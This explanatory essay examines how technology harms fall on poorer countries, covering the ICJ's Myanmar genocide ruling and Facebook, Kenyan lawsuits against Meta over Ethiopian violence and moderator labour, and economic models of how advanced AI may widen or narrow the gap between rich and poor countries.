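In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice for breaking the Genocide Convention. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Keitner (2026) notes in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court had never before found a state responsible for genocide.

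Facebook provided evidence of the army's intent in the case. The Gambia relied on the IIMM's analysis of the army's hidden pages, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The Court treated discriminatory laws, the pattern of the attacks and the army's campaign of hate speech as circumstantial evidence of an intent to destroy the Rohingya as a group. Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*, quotes the Court's finding that hate speech and discrimination created "an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". The six dissenting judges thought the army might instead have meant to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively.

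The Court voted 14 to one to reject a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. It was not convinced that the posts were direct appeals for genocide or that their authors meant to destroy the Rohingya. This finding would make it harder to accuse Meta of complicity in incitement, but it has little bearing on a negligence claim, which does not require genocidal intent.

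Only states can be parties before the Court, so it could not decide whether Meta was liable. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar must make it safe for displaced Rohingya to come home. It must also return what they lost, or an equivalent, and compensate them for any remaining loss. Within two years it must tell the Court what it has returned and what compensation it plans to offer. The judgment is final, but Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment", AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports. If Myanmar refuses to comply, The Gambia can turn to the UN Security Council, but China or Russia could veto any action, so Myanmar may never pay. The Rohingya have no judgment against Meta, which could easily pay them compensation.

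### Ethiopians in Kenya's High Court

In November 2021, during the war between Ethiopia's government and forces from the Tigray region, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. In the preceding weeks, Facebook posts had shown his photograph, given details of where he lived and accused him of supporting the rebels. His son Abrham Meareg says he repeatedly reported the posts, and that Facebook did not tell him it was removing one of them until eight days after the murder.

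Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher who had received death threats on Facebook. They argue that Facebook's ranking spread hateful posts because these drew strong reactions, and that Meta knew how to limit the danger. After a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Meta took emergency measures to reduce the spread of inflammatory posts. The claimants say it did not do the same for Ethiopia, and that this was discrimination. According to Toussaint Nothias of New York University, they want Meta to demote violent posts and employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages. Meta has replied that its rules ban incitement, that it has invested heavily in moderation, and that it employs people with local knowledge.

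Meta also argued that a Kenyan court had no authority to hear the case because the company is based in the United States and Ireland. Meta has some reason to worry, since a website that anyone can visit could face lawsuits in every country, under conflicting laws. But this case has a closer link to Kenya, because moderators in Nairobi reviewed Ethiopian posts.

In April 2025 the High Court refused to throw out the case. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains that the judge considered the constitutional rights claims too serious to dismiss while the facts were in dispute. The judge also asked for a bench of several judges because the legal questions were new and complex. The decision allows a trial but does not establish that Facebook's ranking contributed to anyone's death.

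Section 230 does not bind Kenyan judges, but it could still matter if the claimants win. Meta keeps most of its money outside Kenya, so the claimants might have to ask an American court to enforce the award. A 2010 law stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that Section 230 would have blocked. This is not mainly a defamation case, but Meta would probably argue that the same principle applies.

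### Who employed the Nairobi moderators

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi until it dismissed him in 2019, after he tried to organise his colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta for human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop moderating for Meta, which put about 260 jobs at risk. More than 180 moderators sued that March, calling the redundancies retaliation for Motaung's case and saying Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Sama said it was leaving moderation to concentrate on labelling images and video. It offered severance pay, a flight home and a year of counselling.

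Normally, only the company that signs an employment contract has an employer's duties. Meta denied being the moderators' employer because Sama had signed their contracts. The usual rule makes sense when a firm hires an independent cleaning company, but it is less convincing when the client controls the work in detail. The moderators said that Meta supplied the software and training materials and set the quality standards. One said she was expected to review 500 to 1,000 items a day and spend no more than about a minute on each. Even 500 items would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

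On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya of the Employment and Labour Relations Court accepted much of this argument in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms* (2023). He found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. He ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' jobs open, pay them and provide proper medical care. But the ruling was interim, meant to protect the moderators until trial, and according to the official law report another court has since reviewed it. Foxglove, a British organisation that supports the moderators, welcomed the ruling in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* but acknowledged that the finding about Meta still had to be confirmed at the main hearing.

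The interim order achieved little for the moderators. Mediation failed later in 2023, and their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December another judge refused to hold Meta in contempt for not paying the wages, finding that it had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed the court (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, 2023).

Meta was also still arguing that Kenyan courts could not hear the moderators' cases, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, so both cases can go to trial. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* reports that the moderators want mental health support like that at Meta's offices in California and Dublin. Motaung had waited 28 months to learn that he could sue Meta in Kenya, and the Ethiopian claimants later waited just as long. Such delays are harder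 on people who are ill or unemployed and have to live without compensation than on a large company that has to pay lawyers.

In April 2026 the labour court ordered several officials to answer questions about their written evidence. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* names one of them as Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director. She had denied in a sworn statement that Meta was involved in hiring or dismissing moderators, and the moderators' lawyers want to challenge this. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and told Sama and Meta to respond to it. These procedural rulings helped the moderators, but the court did not decide whether Meta employed them or whether either company broke the law. It had not yet set a date for the main hearing.

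If the court decides that Sama was the moderators' only employer, they could win and still recover very little, because Sama is closing down.

The 30 people who sued in 2026 did several kinds of work for Meta through Sama, including labelling video from Meta's smart glasses. One told the court that on his first day he was given only sexual material, which was not in his job description, and that some of the videos he handled involved children. The group wants the court to cancel the secrecy agreements and award damages. Muthoni reports that they are claiming 3.6 billion shillings in total and 100 million each, but 30 claims of 100 million would total 3 billion.

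### Proving that Meta caused the harm

None of these courts has decided whether Meta's conduct caused the harm. The moderators can probably prove this more easily than the other plaintiffs, because company records should show what they watched and many have a medical diagnosis. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. The companies may also argue that war in their home countries had already traumatised some moderators.

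Abrham Meareg can point to particular posts about his father, who was murdered a few weeks later. He may still have to show that the killers, or the people who sent them, had seen the posts. To win on his claim about how Meta ranks posts, he would also need evidence that they would have been less likely to see these posts in a feed that showed the newest first.

The Rohingya who sued in California would have had the hardest case to prove. The first plaintiff fled after the army detained her father in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online. Others fled in 2017 from soldiers who would probably have attacked anyway. A court would have had to separate Facebook's contribution to the harm from the army's, for a very large group of people with different histories.

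Meta's records of who saw which posts, and why, could help settle these questions. The Gambia asked an American court for material that Facebook had deleted, and a magistrate judge granted much of the request in September 2021. A more senior judge overturned most of that order in December, citing a law that protects the privacy of users' communications. Claimants can usually demand a company's internal documents before a trial, but the Rohingya case ended before that stage. The Ethiopian case may be the best remaining chance for a court to examine how Facebook ranked posts during a war.

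### What Meta changed after 2018

Meta changed its practices in Myanmar because of pressure from the public and politicians, not a court order. By the end of 2018 it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers and had begun removing false rumours that could lead to violence. That December it took down another 425 pages, many with hidden links to the army. In February 2021, after the army seized power, Meta banned the armed forces from Facebook altogether.

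Facebook also improved its software for detecting hate speech in Burmese. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it. A year later it reported 63%. This was a real improvement, but the percentage covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on, so it does not show how much it missed. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone could see them. This is a small sample, and Facebook may check advertisements differently from ordinary posts, but these advertisements should have been easy to catch.

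In January 2025 Meta reversed part of this approach. Zuckerberg said its systems were removing too many harmless posts and restricting legitimate debate. The company ended its fact-checking programme only in the United States, and relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender. It also decided to use automated detection mainly for illegal material and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child abuse, and to act on less serious ones only after a user complained.

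Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic material rose from at most 0.07% to about 0.09% of what people viewed on Facebook. These figures are not specific to Myanmar, so they don't show whether hatred of the Rohingya increased there. Meta still bans calls for violence and comparisons of ethnic groups to animals, but much hateful speech is milder than that, and waiting for complaints worked badly in Myanmar before 2018. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that online hatred of Rohingya refugees is now surging in other parts of Southeast Asia, and calls on governments there to make the platforms act.

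## How advanced AI could widen or narrow the gap between countries

The way one company ran one product, Facebook, contributed to harm in Myanmar. AI that can do most mental work could affect poorer countries much more broadly, by changing what they earn from exports, what they pay to borrow and how much their governments need their citizens. It could also give these countries expert knowledge at very low cost. Economists can model some of these effects, but the evidence so far comes from a few years of chatbot use and a small number of trials.

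### When machines replace exported labour

Many poorer countries pay for their imports by selling things that take a lot of labour, such as clothes or telephone support. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model what happens when producers can use machines for more of that work. World output, Y, depends on capital, K, and labour, L:

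Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of tasks that capital does and, in a competitive market, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, so each worker's wage is (1 − α)Y/L. For a country that sells only labour, this wage is also its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

Suppose the world has 100 workers and 400 units of capital, and capital does half of the tasks. Country A has 50 of the workers and owns all the capital, while country B has only the other 50 workers. AI then raises capital's share of the tasks to 60%. In rounded figures:

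| | Before | Soon after | Once capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 400 | 400 | 892 |
| World output | 200 | 230 | 372 |
| Wage per worker | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Income of A | 150 | 184 | 297 |
| Income of B | 50 | 46 | 74 |

World output rises by 15% at first, but wages fall by 8% because workers' share of output shrinks faster than output grows. A gains 34 and B loses 4, so the change easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Workers in A lose too, but A's government can tax the owners of capital to compensate them. B has no capital owners to tax, so it would depend on a transfer from A to compensate its workers.

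B's loss may be temporary, as the last column shows. AI makes capital more profitable, so investors add more of it until the return falls back to its old level. Each worker then has more machines to work with, and the wage ends up 49% higher than it was at the start. B is now richer than before, although its share of world income has fallen from 25% to 20%. How much B suffers in the meantime depends on how long the investment takes. Where people already live close to subsistence, even a few years of lower wages could be disastrous.

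Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why wages might not recover. First, production also needs land and minerals, and people can't make more of these as they can machines. If these resources are scarce enough, their owners can take all the gains and some of what others earned before. Second, machines might become able to do everything a worker does, which would require capable robots as well as AGI. Employers would then pay a worker no more than it costs to run the machine that could replace her, and the long-run gains would go to the owners of natural resources. A copper exporter might do well in such a world, but an oil exporter might not if AI helps its customers use less oil.

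These numbers are only an illustration. With 1,600 units of capital instead of 400, the same change would immediately raise the wage from 2.00 to 2.11, because the extra output would outweigh the workers' smaller share. The model shows that a whole country can lose from a technology that enriches the world, but not that one will. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, since its economy no longer depends on cheap labour.

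### Profits and taxes

Automation costs a country much more when it replaces work for foreign customers than when it replaces work for local ones. Suppose a shop in Nairobi replaces a bookkeeper who earned $300 a month with a $50 monthly subscription to an American AI model. The bookkeeper loses her income, but only $50 a month leaves Kenya. The shop keeps the other $250, which Kenya's government can tax. Now suppose an American bank stops paying a call centre in Manila $1,000 a month for each worker and uses AI instead. The Philippines loses the whole $1,000, and the saving goes to the bank and its AI supplier.

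Korinek and Stiglitz expect a few "superstar" firms to supply AI to the whole world from a handful of countries. Those countries' governments would be best placed to tax the profits, and would have little reason to stop the firms from overcharging foreigners. Open models, which anyone can download for free, limit how much the firms can overcharge, because customers can switch to them. But the World Bank notes that the share of important new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

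Some developing countries earn money from the AI boom. One chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report puts developing countries' share of exports of AI-related hardware and components at between a third and two fifths, depending on the definition, though the report's overview gives about half. China exports the most, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Most of the roughly 3,600 AI start-ups the Bank looked at in developing countries adapt existing models for other businesses, so they pay the models' owners but keep the value they add.

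### Interest rates and debt

AI could also hurt countries that neither use it nor compete with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, argues that investment in AI is likely to raise interest rates around the world. Governments in poorer countries would then have to pay more to borrow, because lenders could earn good returns from AI instead. Some governments that can barely pay their debts today might default.

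Faster growth is another reason to expect higher interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In a standard formula, which Korinek and Stiglitz also use, the long-run interest rate after inflation is roughly ρ + ηg, where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. If ρ is 1% and η is 1, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the interest rate from 3% to 5%.

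A government might owe 60% of its country's GDP and refinance a fifth of that debt each year. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, its annual interest bill rises by 0.24% of GDP after the first year and by 1.2% once it has refinanced all the debt. If it collects 15% of GDP in taxes, the full increase takes 8% of its tax revenue. Countries that borrow mostly from development banks at low, fixed rates would be less affected.

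Tadepalli, a development economist who moved into AI safety, says he struggles with international macroeconomics and that his opinions "are worth very little", but the argument is still plausible. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook, IMF says*, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sees more countries becoming vulnerable to rising debt. But war in the Middle East has also pushed up oil prices and inflation, which can raise interest rates independently of AI.

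### People without digital records

A fruit seller in Lagos may run a sound business without a bank account, receipts or a tax number. Lechuga López and Lara would call her economically invisible, because the systems used to decide on loans, insurance and public aid cannot reliably check her identity, income or risk. Their "invisibility hypothesis" is that AI will take over more of these decisions and favour people with standard digital records. AI would not replace the fruit seller, but a lender's software would refuse her a loan. She would then buy less stock and make fewer recorded sales, which would weaken her next application.

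Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, people anywhere can get expert help, so it matters much less where they were born. In the worst, rich regions no longer need poorer countries' workers or customers and ignore them, whereas colonial powers at least depended on the people they exploited. They think the most likely future is a more extreme version of the present, in which well-connected people in poor countries prosper and informal workers gradually lose access to services.

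The paper offers no data of its own on this hypothesis, and the evidence in the World Bank's report is mixed. In Kenya, Safaricom applied AI to mobile-money and airtime records to offer credit to 18 million people whom banks had not served. In Bangladesh, however, a system based on phone data was worse than traditional methods at finding poor households for cash payments. Banks had little information about most informal workers long before AI, so a lender that can use phone records may well be an improvement for them. The hypothesis is more convincing where software replaces a person who knew the applicant, such as a village official or a wholesaler who gave credit on trust. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so even a modest effect could reach many people.

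### War, repression and loss of control

Abungu and colleagues discuss six dangers of highly capable AI: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, the dominance of Western culture, and mass death if AI escapes human control. They argue that existing conflicts and weak institutions make poorer countries especially vulnerable.

Autonomous weapons put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which removes one reason not to start a war. Abungu and his co-authors argue that the poorest countries won't need their own chips or engineers to get these weapons, because foreign governments already arm the sides in many wars and prices will fall. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have all been accused of supplying weapons to the warring factions in Sudan.

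A dictator also depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot protesters or may overthrow him. AI that obeys orders would make him less dependent on them. People in a country with independent courts could challenge its use, but many poorer countries have corrupt judges or no data protection law. Tadepalli worries about a related problem called the "intelligence curse". Governments educate people and treat their illnesses partly because the economy needs their work, so a government that gets its income from machines has less reason to do either. He is not worried about rich countries because he thinks their democratic norms are strong enough, but this may be too optimistic.

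The argument about manipulation is weaker. Surveys find that people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, and Abungu and his co-authors think this trust makes them easier to deceive. But it could also lead them to adopt useful tools sooner.

Weak institutions also matter less if humans lose control of AI, since the catastrophe would reach countries with strong institutions too. Abungu and colleagues object mainly that this would be unfair. People in poorer countries have little influence over how companies build AI and may gain less from it, yet they share the risk of dying from it, which is an externality of AI development. Abungu and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of the six dangers is, and much of their evidence comes from expert predictions or less capable systems. Their list is therefore more useful for seeing where harm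 would be worst than for judging how much to expect.

### Cheap expertise, imported machines and new crops

AI's most immediate benefit for poorer countries is expertise, because they have few doctors, engineers and agricultural advisers. According to the World Bank, AI analysis of medical images in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened each day for a complication of diabetes by nearly 40%. A service called Ask Viamo Anything lets callers in countries such as Zambia ask a question aloud, for example about a crop or an illness, and hear a spoken answer. It works on basic phones without an internet connection.

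Cheap AI advice can still be wrong for the place where it is used. In Nigeria, an AI tool for clinicians recommended too many laboratory tests because its advice reflected medical practice in richer countries. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped small businesses that were already doing well but made weaker ones perform worse. The more successful owners asked follow-up questions until the advice fitted their business, while the others tended to accept generic suggestions.

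Poorer countries could also catch up by importing machines. Training a generation of engineers takes decades, but a self-driving tractor can arrive by ship in weeks with much of the know-how built in. Tadepalli takes this idea from Rafael Latham-Proenca and considers it the most promising route to growth. The main obstacle is paying for the machines, which would be harder if AI also raises interest rates. East Asian governments once financed investment by holding down the interest that savers received, and other governments could do the same at savers' expense. Income from self-driving tractors would go first to their owners, whereas factories that employed many people spread income through wages. Most people would therefore benefit only if the government taxed and redistributed some of the tractor income.

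Tadepalli expects most of AI's long-run effect to come from what it helps people invent. Companies and universities do little research on the crops of poor countries because breeding and testing new varieties costs too much for the likely return. If AI lowers that cost, African farmers, who mostly missed the gains of the Green Revolution decades ago, might get better cassava or millet. The same could happen with medicines for diseases that mainly affect poor people. But these discoveries would still have to reach the people who need them, and AI does not by itself pay for clinics or roads.

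### Measuring which jobs AI could do

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs it could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. For each job AI could automate, there are 3.6 it could make more productive in poorer countries, but only 1.3 in rich countries. The main reason is that a smaller share of workers in poorer countries have office jobs.

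Researchers produce such figures by treating each occupation as a list of tasks and asking experts, or an AI model, how well AI could do each one. In one well-known version, they ask whether AI could help someone do the task at least twice as fast without lowering the quality. In a simplified example, if AI could do nine of a data-entry clerk's ten tasks, the job would count as highly exposed and at risk of automation. If AI could help with four of a nurse's ten tasks, it would be more likely to help the nurse than to replace her. Researchers then combine these scores with the number of people in each occupation.

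Estimates of how many jobs AI will affect depend heavily on definitions. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, says AI will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That is more than the sum of the World Bank's two shares in either group of countries. The Bank acknowledges that exposure differs from actual use, and that the scores involve judgement and ignore new occupations AI may create. The version of the scores it relies on started from a list of tasks for occupations in Poland. A Polish shop assistant and a market trader in Malawi may have the same job code but do quite different work, and the trader may not have electricity.

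These measures also miss the loss that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. A garment worker in Bangladesh has a low score because a chatbot can't sew. But if robots elsewhere become able to sew more cheaply than she does, her wage will fall even if no machine enters her factory. The 4.5% covers only jobs that generative AI could do directly. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, AI could do or help with a quarter of jobs in developing countries by 2035. If AI can also do routine manual work, the figure is more than half.

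### Effects on jobs so far

A study of online job advertisements in 84 economies found that demand for the most replaceable kinds of work fell clearly in high-income countries after the release of ChatGPT. In other countries, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. But employers in poorer countries fill many jobs without advertising them online, so the data mostly cover the formal, urban part of those economies.

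Some workers in developing countries have already lost opportunities. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly listings by about 20% for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace. One large freelance platform reported that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Other researchers have found that AI has no effect on outsourcing, or even increases it by making foreign workers more productive.

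These jobs matter out of proportion to their number. According to the World Bank, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019. Outsourced business services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. Like the labelling jobs that disappeared in Nairobi, these outsourced jobs depend on foreign clients who can leave. Tadepalli thinks growth based on exporting such services is already "dead", though he doubts that many other countries could have copied India's success with it. The evidence doesn't yet show a collapse, but most of it comes from before AI agents could do a full day's skilled work.

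### Who uses AI

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use it as one in a low-income country. The share of jobs suited to AI was only about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. These figures greatly understate AI use in China, where people mostly use other chatbots. They may also count some people in rich countries twice, because someone with a phone and a laptop can look like two users.

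Counting other AI tools makes the gap look smaller. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. Use also varies widely among rich countries, with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States.

Surveys of companies in 2026 also show a smaller gap. In India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, an average of 20% of firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated processes, the figures were 10% and 24%. American firms were therefore 1.7 times as likely to use chatbots and 2.4 times as likely to use agents and automated processes. This fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that new technologies now reach poorer countries quickly but are used less intensively there. The surveys covered only formal firms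 with at least five employees, so they left out the small family businesses where a large share of people in these countries work.

The World Bank expects the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries to widen over the next decade, from 24 to 46 percentage points. This is partly because it assumes that AI will spread much as the internet did, eventually reaching 95% of people in high-income countries but only 75% elsewhere. AI on ordinary phones could spread faster, as mobile money did in Kenya.

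### Growth with and without AI

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the saving on each task by the task's share of the economy and the share of firms that use AI for it. Suppose AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 25%. In a rich country, these tasks make up 20% of the economy and a quarter of firms use AI for them, so the total saving is 1.25%. In a poor country, they make up 10% of the economy and only 5% of firms use AI for them, so the total is 0.125%. Most of that tenfold difference comes from how many firms use AI rather than from the kinds of work people do. The World Bank reaches a similar conclusion with real data, attributing about two thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains to wider use in advanced economies.

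In the Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing economies. Developing economies still grow faster, but the difference in growth rates shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At these new rates, their output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. Their populations also grow faster, so their average incomes would catch up even more slowly.

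When the World Bank (2026) released its report in August, it said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The report's growth estimates are far below that pace. They could be too low if AI makes important discoveries or if poorer countries adopt it sooner than expected, and too high for countries whose exports AI replaces.

Growth in 2026 has already been very uneven. The IMF reported in October that 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reports. In the first quarter, the main exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).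 The rest of the world fell slightly short of its forecasts. By October the hardest-hit countries included many low-income energy importers that sell little to the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Their currencies had weakened and real incomes were falling.

The war makes it hard to tell how much of this divergence is due to AI. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has raised the price of oil by about 41%, and the economies of Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain will each shrink by more than a tenth. Growth would probably have become more concentrated even without AI. Still, the figures show that Malaysia and Thailand can gain from an AI boom without building leading models, but few low-income countries have the factories to do the same.

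### AI in schools

The World Bank reports that teachers in Sierra Leone increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of web search. The assistant was cheaper and gave them more useful advice on matching lessons to their students' skill levels. Teachers were more likely to use such tools when someone had shown them how to fit the tools into their work. This early evidence suggests that teachers valued the assistant, but it doesn't show that their students learned more.

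AI tutoring programmes have improved learning in several countries, according to the same report, but many schools lack the basics they require. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access, by the World Bank's count.

AI tutors may also help stronger students most, as the Kenyan adviser helped the more successful business owners. A student who already understands fractions can probably ask better questions and notice when an explanation doesn't help. If so, AI tutors could bring Sierra Leone's best students closer to those in richer countries while leaving its weakest students further behind their classmates.

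## Whether the past cases are a guide to AGI

### The argument from history

Economic models leave open whether AI will make poorer countries richer or poorer, so many writers turn to history instead. They seldom set out their argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. In the past cases, costs fell on people who had little control over the technology, little weight as customers or voters, and no court or fund that could make anyone pay.
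2. Those conditions are a large part of the reason the costs fell on them and stayed there.
3. Companies are developing AGI under the same conditions.
4. AGI's costs will therefore probably fall in the same way unless the conditions change.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the UN's development agency, UNDP, compares AI with the steam engine, which helped industrial countries pull ahead of the rest in the nineteenth century. It warns that "while capability concentrates at the top, risks radiate downward". LSE's *A new great divergence* (2025), on the same agency's research, agrees that "the risk of repeating history is real". UNDP slightly oversimplifies that history. It describes "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, but Comin and Mestieri put Western incomes at nearly twice everyone else's by 1820. Okolo (2025), in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Stronger Together*,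 argues that AI's harms are uneven, citing climate damage, data labelling and poor content moderation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that AGI could centralise power further "unless ownership models and economic incentives change".

There is fairly good evidence that the conditions are the same. American and Chinese companies build the leading models. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister objected to treating developing countries as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that the people AGI will affect most have no part in deciding "what risks are acceptable".

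Redress is also hard to get. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) point out in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies usually keep the staff who handle harm from algorithms at their American headquarters, while regional offices deal with sales and operations. A Kenyan with a complaint may therefore never reach anyone who can act on it, though Aela Callan got little help even at Facebook's headquarters. The United States also opposes international control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the US science adviser told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

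China doesn't fit the argument, since it builds leading models. Some other countries may also have more influence than the argument assumes. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect how safely companies build advanced AI. They could regulate data centres on their territory, the human feedback their workers provide, and local developers who modify open models. They could also influence international rules, as poorer countries did when they argued that public health should come before patents.

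The campaign over patents is the most encouraging precedent, because much cheaper HIV drugs followed. Companies can get around the other kinds of influence more easily by using a data centre or workforce elsewhere. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked their claims on AI to their minerals. Companies can't move a cobalt deposit, but the money from it may not reach the public. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) notes that rare-earth mining boomed in Myanmar after the 2021 coup and helped to finance the military regime.

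### The three cases side by side

| | Climate damage | Facebook in Myanmar | Data labelling and moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Greenhouse gases, mostly from richer countries and China | The army's campaign, aided by weak moderation and probably by ranking | Disturbing material, low pay, sudden loss of contracts |
| Gain to those harmed | Trade, machinery and medicines, but least for the poorest countries | News and contact with relatives | Better pay than most alternatives, at least for ordinary labelling |
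| Was it foreseen? | Yes, by 1990 at the latest | Yes, activists warned Facebook from 2013 | Yes for disturbing material, after an American moderator sued in 2018 |
| Who could have prevented it? | Governments of large emitters, energy companies | Mainly the army, though Facebook could have reduced it | The client companies and their outsourcing firms |
| What was paid? | Nothing to projects from the UN fund by the end of November 2026 | Nothing from Meta; Myanmar owes reparation but may never pay it | Wages, but no final court award to the Kenyan claimants |

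The cases differ most in what the people harmed had gained. Labellers chose the work and most probably earned more because of it, whereas a farmer in Niger gained very little from American coal. The cases are most alike in the last row. Down To Earth's *Climate justice hangs in the balance* reports that governments have promised poorer countries $300 billion a year by 2035, but that money is meant to help them cope with climate change, not to compensate them for damage.

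In all three cases, people knew of the danger years before anyone did much about it. For example, OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse more than a year after Facebook had agreed to pay American moderators with PTSD. There has been more public warning about AGI than about any of the three. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the UN's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If the past cases are a guide, warnings alone will not be enough to prompt action.

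### Cases that went badly

Climate damage, Myanmar and data labelling are well known because something went wrong, so they may be a poor guide to new technologies in general. The political scientist Barbara Geddes illustrated this problem with research on economic growth. Scholars had noticed that five fast-growing countries, including South Korea and Brazil, all kept tight control of their workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) scored repression in these and many slower-growing countries. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth among East Asian countries, but 7% in the larger sample, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes adds that a pattern in hand-picked cases may still hold elsewhere, but nobody can assume that it does.

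People with little power over a technology can still gain from it if a company can profit from serving them, or if a donor or inventor chooses to help. Indian farmers had no control over wheat breeding in Mexico, and Kenyans had no say in the invention of the mobile phone. No court could have made the inventors share anything with either group, yet both gained a great deal. Volvo's customers abroad couldn't have forced it to open its seat-belt patent, but it did so anyway. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

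But even the successful technologies harmed some people, and they were rarely compensated. Nobody compensated the farmers whose grain prices fell during the Green Revolution, or the villages in Punjab whose groundwater ran low. This suggests that the conditions in the argument have more effect on who is left with losses than on whether a technology does harm overall.

Facebook's moderators are a useful comparison because they did similar work in countries with different courts. The Americans sued in 2018 and settled by 2020, for about $4,700 each on average before legal fees. Daniel Motaung sued in Kenya in 2022 and was still waiting for a trial in December 2026. The Kenyans are also suing over their dismissal, and Facebook chose to settle in America, so the cases aren't identical. HIV treatment allows a comparison over time, since few Africans received it before an international fund helped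 pay for it.

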